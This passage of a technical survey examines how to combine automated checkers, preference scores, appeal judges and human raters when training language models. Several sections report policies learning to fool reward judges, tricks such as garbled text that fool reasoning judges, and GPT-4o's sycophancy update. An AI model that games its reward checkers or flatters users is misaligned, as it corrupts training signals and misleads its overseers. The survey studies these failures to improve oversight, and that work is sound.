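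The preference score in these mathematics runs came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had trained the model on automatically produced labels, as described in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The experiment therefore tested a checker against another automated judge of correctness, and provides little evidence about how G3PO would treat human preferences.

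### When the checker is wrong

Under strict priority, an output that the checker wrongly passes ranks above every output it fails, and one that it wrongly fails ranks below every output it passes. If the checker wrongly passes A and wrongly fails B, strict priority still picks A. Pronesti and colleagues warn that the checker's errors reach the policy in full, whereas in a weighted sum the preference score can partly offset them.

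Whether A is more likely than B to be correct depends on the error rates of both sources. In the earlier batch, the checker accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and the raters accept 85% and 20%. A preference score of 0.2 counts here as a rejection and 0.9 as an acceptance. If exactly one of A and B is correct, and the errors are independent, A is the correct one about 78% of the time. If the checker is instead a weak test suite that accepts 30% of wrong outputs, the raters are careful reviewers who accept only 10%, and the other rates stay the same, A is the correct one only about 29% of the time, and strict priority usually picks the wrong output.

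These rules suit mathematics best, because answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers. The audits of coding tasks found that tests accept wrong patches far more often. A policy that learns to trick weak tests would keep outscoring honest attempts that fail, however much the reviewers disliked the trick. The preference score could count against the trick only in groups that also contain an honest pass. Strict priority makes most sense when passing is necessary and false positives are rare. Where tests also reject good patches for using the wrong function name, a weighted sum can let a reviewer overrule them.

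### Using preferences only when everything fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses only the checker's verdicts whenever they differ within a group. Output A gets a positive advantage and output B gets a negative one, regardless of their preference scores. If every output passes, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The method uses a process reward model only if every output fails.

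It then gives each step of a solution its own advantage. If *r*ᵢₖ is the score of step *k* in output *i*, which has *S*ᵢ steps, then the credit for step *j* is the total from that step to the end:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{ik}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Adding the scores of later steps to a step's own score is meant to credit it for the good steps it leads to. A possible flaw is that totals grow with length. If step scores run from 0 to 1, the first step of an eight-step solution that scores 0.5 throughout gets a credit of 4, while the first step of a three-step solution with perfect scores gets 3.

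Keeping the preference score out of mixed groups prevented a large loss of accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the process reward model's overall scores got 31.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the same scores were used only in groups where every answer failed, it got 71.0%, about the same as with the checker alone (71.1%).

The evidence that the fallback adds anything is weaker. The full method beat the checker alone by 12.6 points on one competition benchmark, and by less than three points on each of the other five. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 12%, but this is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain was 1.6. Most of the 12% comes from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more problem solved out of 30.

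A fallback may also be used very often. Before training, every sampled answer failed on 42% to 46% of the prompts in one dataset and on 79% to 83% of those in a harder one, depending on the model. One pass of ordinary training barely changed these rates. The process reward model's scores also matched correctness much less closely on the harder dataset, so training would rely on it more often where it was less reliable. In coding tasks, the tests may be broken when every answer fails, and a preference score would hide the fault.

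### Dropping the conflicts

A developer can also leave disputed outputs out of training. With the same cut-offs as before, this would exclude both A and B.

Zhang and colleagues used this method, which they call consensus filtering, to make training data for their process reward model. They labeled the steps of each solution automatically in two ways. In the first, a model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. In the second, a 72-billion-parameter language model judged the steps. They kept a solution only if both sets of labels agreed on where the first error was.

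Filtering kept only about 40% of 860,000 solutions. On average, a reward model trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels, and much better than one trained on all the labels from finished solutions. Using less than half the data also saved a good deal of training.

Dropping the outputs on which the rater and the checker disagree leaves cleaner labels. In the batch of 1,000 outputs, the checker alone mislabels 100. Dropping the 236 conflicts leaves 764 outputs, of which only 17 have wrong labels if errors are independent. No filter of this kind can remove errors that the rater and the checker share.

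The outputs that disappear are probably not random. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of label and measured how often each one found the first error in a flawed solution.

| Source of labels | School problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution from each step | 62.3% | 12.1% |
| Language model as judge | 44.0% | 22.3% |
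| People | 53.1% | 29.8% |

Both automatic sources were much weaker on hard problems, so they presumably disagreed more often there. If they disagree on 10% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, dropping the disputed cases would cut hard cases from 20% of the data to 10%. Human labels gave the best result on the hard problems with less than a third as many examples, which suggests that at least some disputed cases are worth sending to a person.

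Dropping cases where the two signals conflict creates another problem in reinforcement learning. If the policy finds a trick that the checker wrongly accepts but the preference model rejects, the trick is never penalized. A rule that requires both to accept would at least give it no reward.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek-R1's developers assigned rewards by type of prompt and also introduced them on a schedule. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first stage of reinforcement learning covered only reasoning tasks and used only rule-based rewards, for accuracy, format and keeping to one language. Developers then trained the model on example answers to restore its general abilities, and added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety only during the last stage. The survey's explanation is that reasoning skills are fragile early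 in training and need to be solid before a learned reward can be added safely. This seems sensible given how quickly reward models broke down in some of the mathematics experiments, but the schedule alone doesn't show how much the order mattered.

Adding a preference signal to a reward mixture that already works can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,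 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This case is unusual because the new signal came from real people's clicks. OpenAI doesn't describe the main signal as a checker, and it calls its account of the causes an early assessment, so the episode isn't a clean test of preferences against verification. Still, the same thing could easily happen to a checker in a weighted sum. With equal weights of 0.5, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.45, so A wins. If user feedback is added, also with a weight of 0.5, and users give A 0.3 and B 0.8, A's total becomes 0.75 and B's becomes 0.85, so B wins even though the checker's weight hasn't changed.

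OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the new reward had trained the model to improve.

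## Second checks on rejected outputs and corrections for known error rates

Running a second judge only on outputs that the checker has rejected takes much less compute than running it on every output. The judge is usually a small language model, and an output receives the reward if the judge accepts it. This method suits answer checkers, which seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one because of its format. Even a small model can usually recognize such an answer as correct.

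Appeals can also recover prompts from which the policy would otherwise learn nothing because the checker rejects every output in the group. Early in training runs by Xu and colleagues, the checker found no correct output for 50% of the prompts. When larger language models judged the same outputs, the figure was 35%.

### What appeals have gained

Xu and colleagues made their appeal judge, TinyV, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 labeled answers, half of them correct. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns "True" or "False". A version that reasoned before answering was too slow to use in training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with and without appeals.

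| Benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Average of all four | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The overall gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer. Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers picked because their answers are hard to verify. They also picked training problems on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so gains on an ordinary training set would probably be smaller. But the strict checker graded the other three benchmarks and may have missed some of the improvement there.

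Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to recheck answers that the Math-Verify checker rejected, without training the model for this task. The policy trained with both averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks at its best point, compared with 55.0% for the policy trained with the checker alone. Training took 25.7% longer, presumably because the DeepSeek model reasons before each verdict. On general science questions, where the checker recognized only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

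### What leniency costs

An appeal can only add acceptances, so it reduces false negatives and increases false positives. If the judge accepts a share *a* of the correct outputs it sees and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

$$J_{\text{new}} = J + \text{FNR}\cdot a - (1-\text{FPR})\cdot b$$

Take the checker that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and the batch of 1,000 outputs with 600 correct.

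| Who decides | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J | Share of rewarded outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 6.9% |
| Appeal judge that accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 11.3% |
| Appeal judge that accepts 90% of correct and 2% of wrong | 99% | 11.8% | 0.87 | 7.4% |

A judge with the same error rates as the checker does not raise J. It accepts 54 of the 60 correct outputs that the checker rejected, but also 36 of the 360 wrong ones. To raise J with this checker, the judge has to be more than nine times as likely to accept a correct output as a wrong one.

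The appeal in the middle row leaves J unchanged but changes the signal under GRPO. The average advantage of correct outputs over wrong ones falls from 2.08 to 1.80 if 10% of outputs are correct, and rises from 2.08 to 2.80 if 90% are. Lenient appeals therefore weaken the signal on hard prompts, where a developer might most want to find a few more correct answers.

Some language models are too lenient to recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If that model rechecked the answers that the checker rejected, J would fall from about 0.90 to at most 0.66. The judge that Huang and colleagues used was much stricter. On one dataset, it restored half of the correct answers that the checker had rejected, and 70% of the answers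 it restored were correct. Roughly a tenth of the rejected answers seem to have been correct, which would mean the judge accepted only 2% or 3% of the wrong ones.

Leniency can also be systematic. When Tao and colleagues compared checkers, OpenAI's o3 model gave credit for a set of answers that was only partly correct. A policy trained with such a checker might learn to stop after finding the easy solutions.

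A judge that does better on a fixed test can be easier to exploit. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, it recovered 62% of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49%, and made slightly fewer mistakes among the answers it accepted. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge learned to produce outputs that fooled it, and peaked at 55.6%, below the 57.3% reached with the untuned judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judge's rewards diverged from a stronger model's verdicts near step 450.

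In separate tests, Huang and colleagues found that empty characters and garbled text could fool judges that write out their reasoning, while judges that give a direct verdict were more robust. TinyV also gives a direct verdict, which may help, but its false positive rate is unreported.

Retraining a judge on the tricks that fooled it is a partial defence. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

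### Correcting rewards without changing verdicts

A developer who knows the checker's error rates can leave its verdicts alone and adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction needs both error rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, write this kind of correction as

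$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.125 for an accepted output and −0.125 for a rejected one. Correct outputs then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The rewards are noisier when the checker is weak. If both error rates are 40%, the rewards become 3 and −2, so each checker mistake has a much larger effect.

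In ordinary GRPO this correction does nothing. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid the problem in two ways. One is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had:

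$$\hat\sigma^2 = \text{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\bar r)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward. In a large group where half the outputs are correct, the first term is 0.39 and the second is 0.14. Subtracting the second from the first gives the true variance, 0.25. An accepted output's advantage then rises from +1 to +1.25, and a rejected output's falls from −1 to −1.25.

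The correction multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it pushes the policy harder than before away from a correct answer that the checker rejected, and the other outputs have to make up for this. With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates, the multiplier is 1/J for every prompt. This scaling makes sense if training includes a drift penalty, because checker errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty. But a developer could get much the same update by lowering the penalty and raising the learning rate.

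El Mansouri and colleagues tested the Dr. GRPO version on GSM8K's school maths problems and on programming problems. They flipped correct verdicts at random in some runs and used real reward models in others. To estimate a reward model's error rates, they held out about 1,500 answers and corrupted half of them.

| Policy and source of reward | FPR / FNR | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
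|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, random errors, maths | 10% / 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, random errors, maths | 10% / 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath reward model | 2% / 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath reward model | 2% / 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reward model for code | 53% / 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reward model for code | 53% / 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

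The correction helped in every row, but the reason is unclear. Llama reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and only 65.7% with error-free ones. Correcting noisy rewards can't provide more information than error-free rewards contain, so something else must have contributed. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest a regularizing effect, and the larger updates may also have helped.

Their experiments with ordinary GRPO also suggest that results vary a good deal from run to run. In one comparison, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the corrected rewards alone and 79.1% when they also adjusted the standard deviation. They take the drop to 72.8% as evidence that both steps are necessary. But their algebra implies that the first two runs should have made the same updates, so the 3.7-point difference is probably chance. Gains of two or three points could also be chance.

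The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. Weights that work are

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} & \text{if the checker accepts} \\ \text{FNR} - 1 & \text{if it rejects} \end{cases}$$

With a false negative rate of 10%, the weights are 0.1 for accepted outputs and −0.9 for rejected ones. Correct outputs then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the false positive rate is also 10%, wrong outputs average 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.8, which is −J, where J is 1 minus the two error rates. The false positive rate affects how strongly training pushes against wrong outputs but not the direction, as long as J is positive. Subtracting the group mean would cancel these weights too, so Cai and colleagues apply them after that step.

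One method estimates a checker's false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 580 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 420, including 60 that are correct. The model would review 42 rejections, of which about 6 would be correct. If it identifies those 6, scaling up gives an estimate of 60 wrongly rejected outputs. Counting all 580 accepted outputs as correct then gives a false negative rate of 60/640, or 9.4%, close to the true 10%. A model that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones would raise the estimate to about 13%. If the developer had that model review all 420 rejections and rewarded every output it accepted, about 36 wrong outputs would receive rewards.

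Gupta and Joshi report that when planted errors depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points, about as much as appeals did in separate experiments.

### When a single error rate misleads

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct, which is false when some answer keys are wrong. Suppose half the questions have correct keys and the checker makes no errors on them, so J is 1. The other half have wrong keys, so the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, and J is −0.4. If the policy is equally accurate on both halves, the overall J is 0.3, and a backward correction multiplies the training signal by about 3.3. This raises the signal from 1 to 3.3 on questions with correct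 keys but also takes it from −0.4 to −1.3 on those with wrong keys, so the policy learns wrong answers faster too.

Separate error rates for each question would solve this, but anyone who knew which questions had a negative J could fix the answer keys for those questions instead. This probably explains why Zhu and Kang got no significant benefit from the forward correction when they trained on wrong answer keys. El Mansouri and colleagues also used one pair of rates for all prompts and left rates that vary by question to future work.

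Tests for code have a similar problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear, whereas existing methods assume that errors are symmetric or independent each time. Answer checkers may also repeat their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain some of it.

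Errors that the policy can exploit are harder still to correct. If a trick always gets a wrong output accepted, the backward correction gives that output a reward of 1.125, the same as an accepted correct output. Measuring the error rates again as the trick spreads would change both rewards but leave them equal. Nobody seems to have tested either correction against such errors. Appeals don't help, because only rejected outputs go to the judge.

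Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method that uses only the checker's verdicts and the rest of the training record is guaranteed to reduce the wrong outputs that the checker accepts without also reducing correct ones. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of program, and one kind is wrong. The training record would be the same whichever kind was wrong, so an update that suppresses the wrong programs in one case would suppress the correct ones in the other. The proof assumes a checker that never rejects correct outputs, but adding false negatives is unlikely to make the problem easier.

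If a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, a developer can train on the rejections alone. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach, which doesn't require knowing the checker's error rates. It pushes the policy away from rejected outputs and treats accepted ones as not yet disproved. However, a rejection shows the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. The method could suit test suites that miss bugs but rarely fail good code. It would be a poor choice for the answer checker that Xu and colleagues audited, which rejected many correct answers.

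### When people should hear appeals

People should review a sample of appeals before the judge's verdicts are used to assign reward, because whether appeals help depends on how often the judge accepts wrong outputs that the checker rejected. In the batch of 1,000, a judge that accepts 2% of wrong outputs restores about 61 outputs, and 12% of them are wrong. A judge that accepts 10% restores 90, and 40% of them are wrong. Fifty careful human verdicts on restored outputs would be enough to tell these two judges apart. The sample should also include some appeals that the judge refused, so that the developer can estimate how many correct outputs the judge still misses. These should be mixed in without labels so that reviewers can't guess the judge's verdict.

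Another sample is worth taking whenever the developer changes the judge, or when the share of rejections that the judge overturns starts to rise. A rise may mean that the policy has moved to a format the checker can't read, or that it has learned to fool the judge. Either would raise the training reward. The sample should be random even if the developer also sends people the cases on which the judge is least confident, because the judge may be very confident about outputs that fool it.

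Some appeals need a decision about the rules. If the policy finds three of four solutions, a reviewer can see that the answer is incomplete, but the developer has to decide whether incomplete answers earn any reward and put that in the judge's instructions. Code may fail a test because the test checks for a requirement that the task never stated, and a small model that only compares answers can't determine whether this happened. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested appeals on code, so for now it seems wise to have a programmer confirm such appeals before the code earns a reward. If reviewers keep restoring answers that were rejected for the same harmless difference in format, the developer can add a rule to the checker so that those answers no longer need an appeal.

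## Sending disputed cases to human raters

Careful ratings are expensive, so a developer who wants people to settle disputes has to choose which cases to send them. The developer also has to choose what to show raters with each case, because those who know the checker's verdict may simply adopt it. These choices are connected because the checker's reasoning tends to be least reliable on the cases that most need a person.

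A dispute between a rater and a checker can be identified only after both have judged the same output. Having people judge every output would use up the time the developer hoped to save, so most methods try to predict which of the checker's verdicts a careful person would overturn.

### Routing by confidence

The obvious cases to send to human raters are those on which the checker is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and the reference judgment was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers who had labeled every sentence.

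The checker was a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro model that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They defined the checker's confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict.

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority. By either figure, replacing the checker with people would have made the labels worse. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the checker's on the rest raised accuracy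 to 89.3%.

If *s* is the share of cases that go to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of the people and the checker on those cases, then

$$\text{gain} = s\,(h - a) = 0.146 \times (0.713 - 0.605) \approx 0.016$$

Human raters can be worth consulting even when the checker is more accurate than they are overall, as long as the developer can find a group of cases on which the raters do better. Their accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter.

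A gain of 1.6 points is about 30 more correct labels. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, so the 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings, or roughly 50 for each additional correct label. At the experiment's average pace of 25 ratings an hour, that is about two hours of work for each one. This may be reasonable for a benchmark that many developers will use, but it is a lot of work for a single reward among millions.

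The checker made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences that were not sent to raters because its confidence was above 0.62. Even if raters had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so part of the gain may be luck. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the checker alone, which is reassuring, but a developer should still choose the threshold on one labeled sample and test it on another. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes stricter methods that guarantee a chosen level of human agreement among the verdicts a judge keeps. People can agree with a wrong verdict, though, and such guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble the labeled sample, which may stop being true as the policy changes.

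The idea of passing uncertain cases to someone else, which machine learning researchers call selective prediction or learning to defer, is older than today's language models. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues studied how to divide preference labeling between people and language models.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Confidence routing saves little work if the first judge is weak. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast judges that pass uncertain cases to Claude Opus. On one benchmark, a good first judge sent Opus 10% of cases and the pair scored 90.7%, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. A weaker first judge had to send 80% of cases for the pair to score within a point of Opus alone. The second judge was a model, but a weak checker would presumably overload human raters in the same way.

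How the confidence figure is obtained also matters. Jain and colleagues measured how consistently their checker gave the same verdict. Asking a model how confident it is may work much worse. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model predict the rolls of loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

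Lail also separates a judge's uncertainty about what experts would say, which expert labels can reduce, from uncertainty that arises because experts disagree, where another label just adds one more opinion. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Sending people the tenth of the pairs with the highest estimates of the first kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking the pairs by total uncertainty. However, picking the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the more elaborate method has yet to show a clear advantage over this simpler rule on real data.

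If careful raters keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, the specification probably has a gap, and more ratings won't settle the disagreement.

### Finding labels that are probably wrong

Preference labels can also be selected for human review by looking for those that don't fit the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this as follows:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
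2. A reward model learns from those choices.
3. The researchers rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer that GPT-4o chose. A small or negative margin means that the choice doesn't fit the general pattern.
4. They reverse the choices at the very bottom of the ranking automatically, and people relabel the pairs just above them.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the GPT-4o labels with larger margins. The cycle then repeats.

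Accuracy in predicting human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on a set of conversations, with people labeling 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on a set of summaries, with people labeling 7%. Each targeted label brought 15.9 times as much improvement as a human label on a randomly chosen pair for the conversations, and 5.3 times as much for the summaries.

Choosing the right pairs without repeating the human labels or dropping doubtful GPT-4o labels gave 75.8% accuracy on the conversations after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few corrections apparently have little effect while many similar mistakes remain in the training data.

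The ranking is also bad at finding mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer answer, the reward model would learn to do the same and give those pairs a large margin. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample from the top of the ranking, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This check may catch a gross misunderstanding of the task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects a few percent of the pairs.

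### What to show the rater

The checker's output can help or mislead the person rating a disputed case. Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group saw none of the checker's output, and the others saw different parts of it. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong | Agreement with the checker |
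|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 58% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 62% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 74% |

The 45% and the last column are not in the paper but follow from its other figures.

Showing search results and quotations was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on it. They did very well when the checker was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. When raters saw the verdict alone, their accuracy on cases the checker got wrong dropped less, and that drop may have been due to chance. All the groups that received help had read warnings that the checker could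 be wrong.

Routing makes over-reliance more harmful. If raters' accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same on other sentences, showing the reasoning and verdicts would beat showing the evidence alone only when the checker was right on more than about 74% of the cases. It was right on about 60% of the low-confidence sentences. A developer who tests assistants on ordinary outputs could therefore choose the wrong one for the cases that people receive.

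One group saw an argument for each verdict. These raters did not over-rely on the checker, but their accuracy was only 64.9%, perhaps because the text was so long that they ignored it. A bonus that doubled accurate raters' pay had no significant effect on overall accuracy, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Every form of help also made raters slower.

### How much of the gain was practice

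To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and quotations. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and checker to 91.3%, two points above the 89.3% from unaided raters. People from earlier rounds could join the new one, so the search results and quotations may not account for all of the gain.

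Practice evidently improves raters' accuracy. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first. In the later round, combining their majority verdicts with the checker's gave 90.3%, and 90.5% when raters saw the evidence, so the evidence made hardly any difference. Practice may therefore explain much of the earlier gain, though comparing totals across rounds is risky because the number of ratings per sentence differed.

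Once the raters had practice, some kinds of help began to make them less accurate. Those who saw the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right on 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters. People who rate outputs throughout a training run will soon be practised too, so a developer should occasionally have some of them work without help and compare the results.

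### Correction or deference

In those experiments, raters gave one verdict per sentence. Raters can instead give a blind verdict, then see the checker's verdict and reconsider their own. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, did this at Microsoft with their Universal Verifier, a checker that examines an agent's actions and screenshots to decide whether it completed a web task.

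Outside annotators judged recordings of 106 tasks, with at least two people on each. In the first, blind stage, they saw the task, the recording and a list of criteria without scores. In the second stage, they saw the verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed. Cohen's kappa between the annotators and the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. The annotators changed 34 of these judgments, or 16.6%. Thirty-one of the changes were from success to failure, and 33 brought the annotator into agreement with the verifier.

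Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier found failures that people had missed. They may well be right, but the numbers would look the same if the annotators had deferred to the verifier. Suppose blind raters and a checker disagree on 100 cases, and the checker is right on 60 of them. Raters who saw the checker's verdicts and always deferred to them would also accept its 40 errors.

| | Careful raters | Deferential raters |
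|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 33 | 20 |
| Right verdicts abandoned | 0 | 13 |
| New agreements with the checker | 33 | 33 |
| Cases on which raters end up right | 73 | 47 |

The careful raters and the deferential raters each change 33 verdicts, and their agreement with the checker rises by the same amount. The careful raters become far more accurate, while the deferential raters, who accept the checker's verdict in a third of disputes regardless of who is right, barely improve.

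In the DeepMind results, adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised raters' agreement with the checker from 62% to about 74% but lowered their accuracy from 73.3% to 69.8%.

One of the Microsoft annotators described several changes of mind, and at least one was clearly a correction. In that case, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper listing that is visible in the screenshot.

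Another change in judgment came partly from a change in the standard. An agent listed the services available at some UPS locations, and the annotator at first accepted the list because it sounded normal. The verifier flagged that no screenshot showed those services. The list may still have been true, so by changing the judgment the annotator was adopting a rule that claims need visible support. If the developer wants that rule, it belongs in the instructions for the blind stage.

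The blind stage also depended partly on the verifier, which had written the criteria that the annotators used. The same annotator reported becoming more careful after seeing the verifier's objections. If annotators finished both stages of one recording before starting the next, as the paper's description suggests, the objections may also have influenced their later blind verdicts.

To tell whether raters are correcting mistakes or deferring to the checker, someone has to find out who was right. An expert could judge a sample of changed and unchanged cases without seeing the checker's verdict or knowing whether the rater changed the rating. The developer could also show raters a few verdicts it knows to be wrong and measure how often they accept them. A comparison group that reviews cases again without seeing any verdict would also help, because people may notice more failures just by looking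 twice.

### The case for rating blind first

Seeing a model's suggestions can change raters' labels even when they are free to reject the suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective labeling tasks. Suggestions from a language model moved the annotators' labels toward the model's and made the annotators more confident, but not faster. When these labels were used to evaluate models, some scores were much higher than with labels from unaided people. For the same reason, a developer who measures a checker against ratings it has influenced will overestimate its accuracy.

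Blind rating may take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% more time to label emotions in short texts when they could not see a model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers let them see the labels from then on. But this trial had only two people, and the experiment with 410 annotators found no time saving. Even if blind rating does take 50% longer, the extra time seems worthwhile for the small share of cases that reach people.

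A more thorough approach is to have several people judge each case independently. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, did this for 1,128 recordings of agents using computers and phones. Three annotators judged each recording and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings. Two senior reviewers decided each of the other 282 by discussing it together, with the annotators' reasons available to them. Discarding 109 recordings with quality problems left 1,019.

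The labeling and later checks took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each recording kept. That is reasonable for a reference set but impractical for millions of training rewards. Even so, when reviewers re-examined 373 recordings to build a set of hard cases, they found 18 with the wrong label. Reviewers did not re-examine the other recordings, most of which had unanimous labels, so the error rate for those is unknown.

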